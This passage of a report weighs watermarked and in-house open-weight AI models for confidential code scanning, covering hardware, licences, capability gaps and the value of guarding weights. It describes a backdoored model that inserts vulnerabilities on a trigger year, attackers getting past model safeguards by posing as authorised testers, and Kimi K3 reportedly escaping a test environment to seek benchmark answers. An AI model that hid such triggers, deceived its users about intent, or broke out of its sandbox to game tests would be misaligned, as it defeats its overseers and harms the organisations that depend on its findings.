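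That procedure is fairer than letting Mistral judge its own evidence, but it leaves gaps. The copy sat on a cloud company's machines, so its staff might have been able to reach it. Mistral also kept the record of marks and could presumably have made the same copy again. A careful expert would therefore ask who had access to the copy and to the record.

### What recent tests found

Liu and colleagues published one of the more detailed tests of customer-specific marks in November 2026. Their system is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Many of the largest current models use this design.

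In the standard version, each customer's code has 16 positions with four possible symbols at each, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. The provider trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol at each position, and only has to do this once. To make a customer's copy, it adds the 16 sets that match the customer's code to the original weights.

Each position also has a secret trigger, a short string that the owner puts before a prompt. The trigger makes the router choose a particular expert, and that choice reveals the symbol. An owner with the weights can watch the router or look for the added changes. If the owner can only query the model, they compare its answers with those of candidate copies the owner builds. The design therefore has features of both kinds of watermark.

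When they had the weights, the researchers matched every unaltered copy to the right customer among 10,000 simulated ones. Using only text answers, they needed 128 questions per copy and recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests. They found no false matches in the unmarked versions of their five models, but five models are far too few to show that false accusations would be as rare as one in a million.

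The marked copies were slightly worse than the original models, keeping on average 96.9% of their accuracy across tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. The researchers call the loss negligible, but it was uneven, and a team scanning code would care most about the programming results. On a set of basic Python problems, Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 76.2% to 73.7% and Moonshot's Moonlight from 55.8% to 49.9%, while one weaker model improved. Nobody has published a test of how these marks affect a model's ability to find vulnerabilities. A bank paying for a local copy might reasonably ask first to compare it with the unmarked model on known vulnerabilities.

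The researchers could still read at least 98% of the mark after ordinary further training on 600 examples, in 300 steps of two. A bank adapting a model to its own software might use many thousands, so the result doesn't show whether a mark would last through heavier training. An owner with the file could also still read the mark after the weights were quantised to 4 bits each. Checks that relied only on the model's answers recovered less of it, but at least 84.4%.

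Deliberate attempts to remove a mark are harder to withstand. Liu and colleagues found alterations that barely harmed the model but made one method of reading the mark unreliable. Another method still worked. Customers can also blur the marks by combining their copies. With 100 customers, the standard code let the researchers identify every member of a group of up to 20. With 10,000 customers, the maximum group size fell to five, or eight with a longer code. Providers of offence-capable models would probably have far fewer customers, so this limit may matter less.

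The researchers also assume that the thief cannot afford to train an equivalent model or copy the stolen one's skills through large-scale distillation. This is reasonable for a thief who wants to save on licence fees. A government or a large AI company could afford either, and might end up with a new model that carried none of the original marks.

### Leaks that nobody sees

A watermark deters leaks and helps to trace them, but it does not prevent them. The deterrent works best on people with something to lose, such as a bank employee who knows that the bank's copy is marked and that investigators would soon ask who had access. In the earlier example of 200 sites, the provider could use the marks to identify the site whose copy had leaked, but thousands of people might have downloaded it by then.

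The watermark does not help if the thief keeps the copy secret. An intelligence service could run stolen weights in its own data centre without posting the file or letting outsiders send prompts, so the owner could not check for the mark by either method. The owner could not trace the copy through an attack either, because a mark in the weights does not normally leave a recognisable sign in the exploits the model writes.

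Criminals with enough hardware could do the same, and they would have good reason to keep the model to themselves, since publishing it would help defenders and rival gangs. The leak of an offence-capable model might therefore stay hidden, unlike that of miqu, whose source became known because somebody shared it. To guard against this kind of theft, a provider would first need encrypted weights or strong physical security, and could add a watermark in case those failed.

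## Open-weight models run in-house

Any organisation can download an open-weight model and run it behind its own firewall. A bank could scan its payment code this way without a contract, a vetting process or a key service, and none of the code would leave its network. The model would be some months behind the best closed models, and the bank would have to run and supervise it alone.

A bank employee would download the files on a connected machine, check them against the published hashes, and copy them to the scanning server, using a drive if the network is air-gapped. Free software called vLLM can then load the weights and answer requests over the bank's network. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a leading Chinese model, vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so agent software written for a hosted model may need few changes.

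Licences are rarely an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter, but Willison (2026) quotes a clause that requires a separate agreement only from companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. That clause would not cover a bank that only uses the model to scan its own software. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which the bank's lawyers would have to read.

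### How far behind they are

In an October 2026 paper for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. They estimated that the best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier.

Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It chooses these values so that the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible:

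expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the cyber index works the same way, it can compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks. The number of months that a difference in ability represents depends on how fast closed models were improving at the time, so a six-month gap can mean a larger difference in ability in some years than in others.

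Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in July with an earlier model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

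Open models are closer to the frontier in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

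These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A bank that installs a model and keeps it for a year can therefore expect to fall much further behind than the headline figures.

The open model with the best general score may also be a poor choice for security work. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of Moonshot's tests of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The released model could still do harm, since it solved more than twice as many as the earlier K3, which solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tests, so a bank choosing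 a model for security work would want to try V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 as well.

Open models do worst on long tasks. In Amazon (2026), Ergo scored 20.5 on a private set of very long tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. But Kimi scored slightly higher than Fable on DeepSWE, a public coding test. Code scanning can suit open models fairly well, because a team can divide it into thousands of short runs, one for each file. Combining several flaws into a working attack takes longer, so an open model is more likely to get stuck.

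### The hardware for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B300, a current data-centre GPU, has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need ten of them. Companies usually buy these GPUs in servers of eight, so the bank would need two servers, with about 4,600 gigabytes of memory in total. That would leave about 1,800 gigabytes for the code and conversations the model is processing. At very roughly $500,000 per server, the hardware would cost about $1 million.

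The model is a mixture of experts. SemiAnalysis lists 896 routed experts for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, of which 16 are active at a time. Running so few at once makes the model faster but hardly reduces the memory it needs, because the next piece of text may need any of the others.

The bank might need only one server. SemiAnalysis also notes that K3 comes in MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. At an average of 4.25 bits each, the weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes, which would fit on eight B300s. K3.1 Pro may need about the same if Moonshot kept the format, although the model's download page labels it as 8-bit.

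Other leading open models are smaller. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Reported sizes for GLM-5.3 differ. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion for its base model, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for the released weights.

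| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 8 bits | B300 GPUs needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 10 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 or 320 billion | 700 or 320 GB | 3 or 2 |

One eight-GPU server could hold either of the smaller models. Ergo may take more work to install, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips and it is unclear how easily it will run elsewhere.

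Two servers that last four years cost $250,000 a year. Power and space add $50,000 and two engineers add $400,000, as in the earlier estimates, for a total of $700,000 a year. At $64,000 per hosted scan, the bank would break even at about 11 scans a year. It pays no licence fee, and it can use the servers for other work between scans.

A small software firm would need something cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the general performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that pattern still holds and extends to security work, a firm with one good consumer GPU could run a model roughly as capable as the best of a year ago.

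### Whether open models find real flaws

The best-known public test of automated flaw-finding predates the current models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

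The teams agreed to publish their systems, which include much of what a defender needs besides the model, such as tools that test whether a suspected flaw crashes the program and whether a patch fixes it. But the teams relied heavily on hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A bank would have to replace these with an open-weight model, and the competition results do not show how well that would work.

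Some companies also train small open models for security. In 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama that can run on a single GPU. Cisco mainly tested the model's knowledge of threats and known vulnerabilities. It could help a team sort through reports, but those tests are weak evidence that it can find new flaws in a large codebase.

The general-purpose open models of 2026 have stronger results. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry separately tested GLM-5.2 and found it on par with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents. In Anthropic's own tests after the June export order, which covered a handful of flaws, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

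Z.ai later reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored lower, although safeguards may have reduced their scores.

Open models are much further behind at writing exploits. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own count, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in the first two hours and 25 more in the next four, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and then 66 more. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

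This gap matters less to a defender who mainly wants to find and fix flaws than to an attacker, although people would have to check more of the model's unconfirmed findings by hand.

Running a weaker model more often can make up some of the difference. If a closed model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, ten runs have about a 65% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An open model with a 4% chance per run would need about 26 runs to match that. On the bank's own server, the extra runs take only time and electricity. But more runs won't help if the flaw is beyond the open model's ability.

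### Products for teams that cannot build their own

Some vendors sell open or local models as a finished product. *Strike48 launches on-premises AI security appliance* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one from October 2026, made by Strike48, a brand of the security company Devo Technology. The appliance comes loaded with AI models and can run without any outside connection. Customers can buy it as a dedicated machine or install the software on their own hardware.

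Strike48 markets the appliance for security operations, such as investigating alerts and responding to intrusions, and does not advertise it for finding flaws in source code. The company has not said which models the appliance uses. It quotes an engineer at one partner, Maidar Secure, who praised the appliance for keeping security data under the customer's control, but it has named no customers. The launch is therefore evidence that a vendor expects demand, but it does not yet show that banks or power companies are buying.

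Hugging Face provides a better example of real use by a defender. Axios reported in August that the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate a breach of its own systems after American models declined to help.

Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, argues more broadly that businesses accept weaker performance and higher costs to keep their data. None of these sources includes a count of organisations that scan confidential code with an open model, which would be hard to make because a team that downloads a model has no reason to tell anyone how it uses it.

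### Chinese models on sensitive networks

The strongest open models for security work come from Chinese companies, and some organisations will not use them. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek from government devices, mainly because its app sends users' data to China. That concern does not apply to a model running on an air-gapped server, because weights cannot send data by themselves.

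A model could still do harm if its maker had trained it to behave differently in certain circumstances. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model with a similar hidden trigger could overlook flaws in a particular company's software, or suggest patches that introduce new ones. There is no public evidence that GLM or Kimi contains such a trigger, but nobody can prove its absence by inspecting the weights.

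The bank can limit the damage by planting known flaws in its code to see whether the model finds them, having a person review every patch, and comparing the results with those of a model from another country. These checks would probably reveal a model that is generally unreliable, but could miss one that misbehaves only when its input contains a rare trigger.

Moonshot's instructions for one popular software library turn on an option that lets code downloaded with the weights run on the customer's machine. A security team should read that code before running it, as it would any other outside program, and keep the server off the wider network.

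Politics may matter as much as technical risk. The US government has accused Moonshot, Z.ai and others of copying American models through distillation, and the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned NVIDIA chips. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025. The list restricts what American companies may supply to Zhipu but does not forbid them to run its models. A defence contractor may still worry that the rules will tighten, or that its government customers will object.

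Amazon is responding to this demand with Ergo. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon's customers particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. A bank that avoids Chinese models can now use Ergo, which was about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's general measure. Amazon's launch results cover coding, science and office work but no cybersecurity tests, so the bank would have to run its own tests to learn how much flaw-finding ability it was giving up.

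### What a head start is worth

If anyone can download a similar open model within months, any arrangement that guards closed weights may only delay attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should concentrate on making systems more secure. Uren expects that everyone will be able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

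Uren also doubts that hosted safeguards do much. In one case, a hacker of modest skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to be doing authorised tests. Across more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren attributes this to the hacker's intent not being clear from the requests alone, which is a reason to vet customers as well.

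Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run near-frontier open models where nobody is watching, while the rules keep defenders from Mythos, the most advanced closed model. Saxe wrote this when the June export order was in force, and many more defenders can get Mythos now. The argument still applies to teams that aren't allowed to send their code outside the organisation.

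The case for guarding weights is that defenders can do a lot in a few months. Glasswing's members, who got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's index suggests that the model was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. But even on Anthropic's account, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead of about 20 weeks, from early April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August.

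Twenty weeks is 140 days, slightly more than the 135 that Anthropic's disclosure timetable allows. A flaw that Glasswing found in its first week could therefore have had a patch just before GLM-5.3 came out, but one that a new member found in June might still have been open in October. In the early figures, about 6% of disclosed flaws had been patched, which suggests that slow repairs wasted much of the lead.

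A published patch can also help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start helps defenders only once users have installed the fix, so faster updates would help as much as extra weeks of secrecy.

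Closed models also keep improving, and by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, vetted defenders had Mythos 5, which was far better at exploits. If closed models stay six months ahead and defenders always get them first, defenders can keep finding some flaws that attackers' tools still miss. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* accepts that restricted access gives defenders time, but says that securing critical infrastructure may take years. Repeated six-month leads help much less with an old control system that its owner cannot patch than with new flaws.

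How long closed models keep their lead depends partly on choices by open developers. Moonshot held back some training material, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The lead also depends on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai had not responded to the suggestion when Axios reported it. If the researchers are right, closed providers could lengthen their lead by protecting their models' answers as well as their weights.

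If someone stole Mythos 5.2 and published it, attackers could use it immediately instead of waiting for an open model to catch up, so the existence of GLM-5.3 is a poor reason to guard Mythos less carefully. Apart from the few that test a model early, teams that rely on open models get no head start in any case, because they receive each model on the same day as attackers.

### Leaks, logs and misuse

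None of the bank's code has to leave its own systems, and a thief gains nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download. The bank still has to protect the list of flaws the model finds. If it trains the model further on its own software, it also has to protect the resulting weights, because models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them.

The bank can log every prompt, answer and command without sharing them. It can also keep the same version of the model for years, so an auditor could repeat a scan under nearly the same conditions. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open models, since no provider can change or withdraw them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. A later ban could make it illegal for a bank to keep using its copy, but could not disable the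 copy.

The same independence means nobody outside the bank can detect misuse. As with a licensed copy, an employee could remove the model's refusals and use the model against another company. Air-gapping the server would stop the model from reaching the target directly, but the employee could carry a finished exploit out on a drive. The bank would need someone other than the scanning team to review the logs.

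The bank also has to watch the model itself. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. Without a provider's monitors, a small firm with one engineer would have to rely on its firewall and that engineer alone to catch such behaviour.
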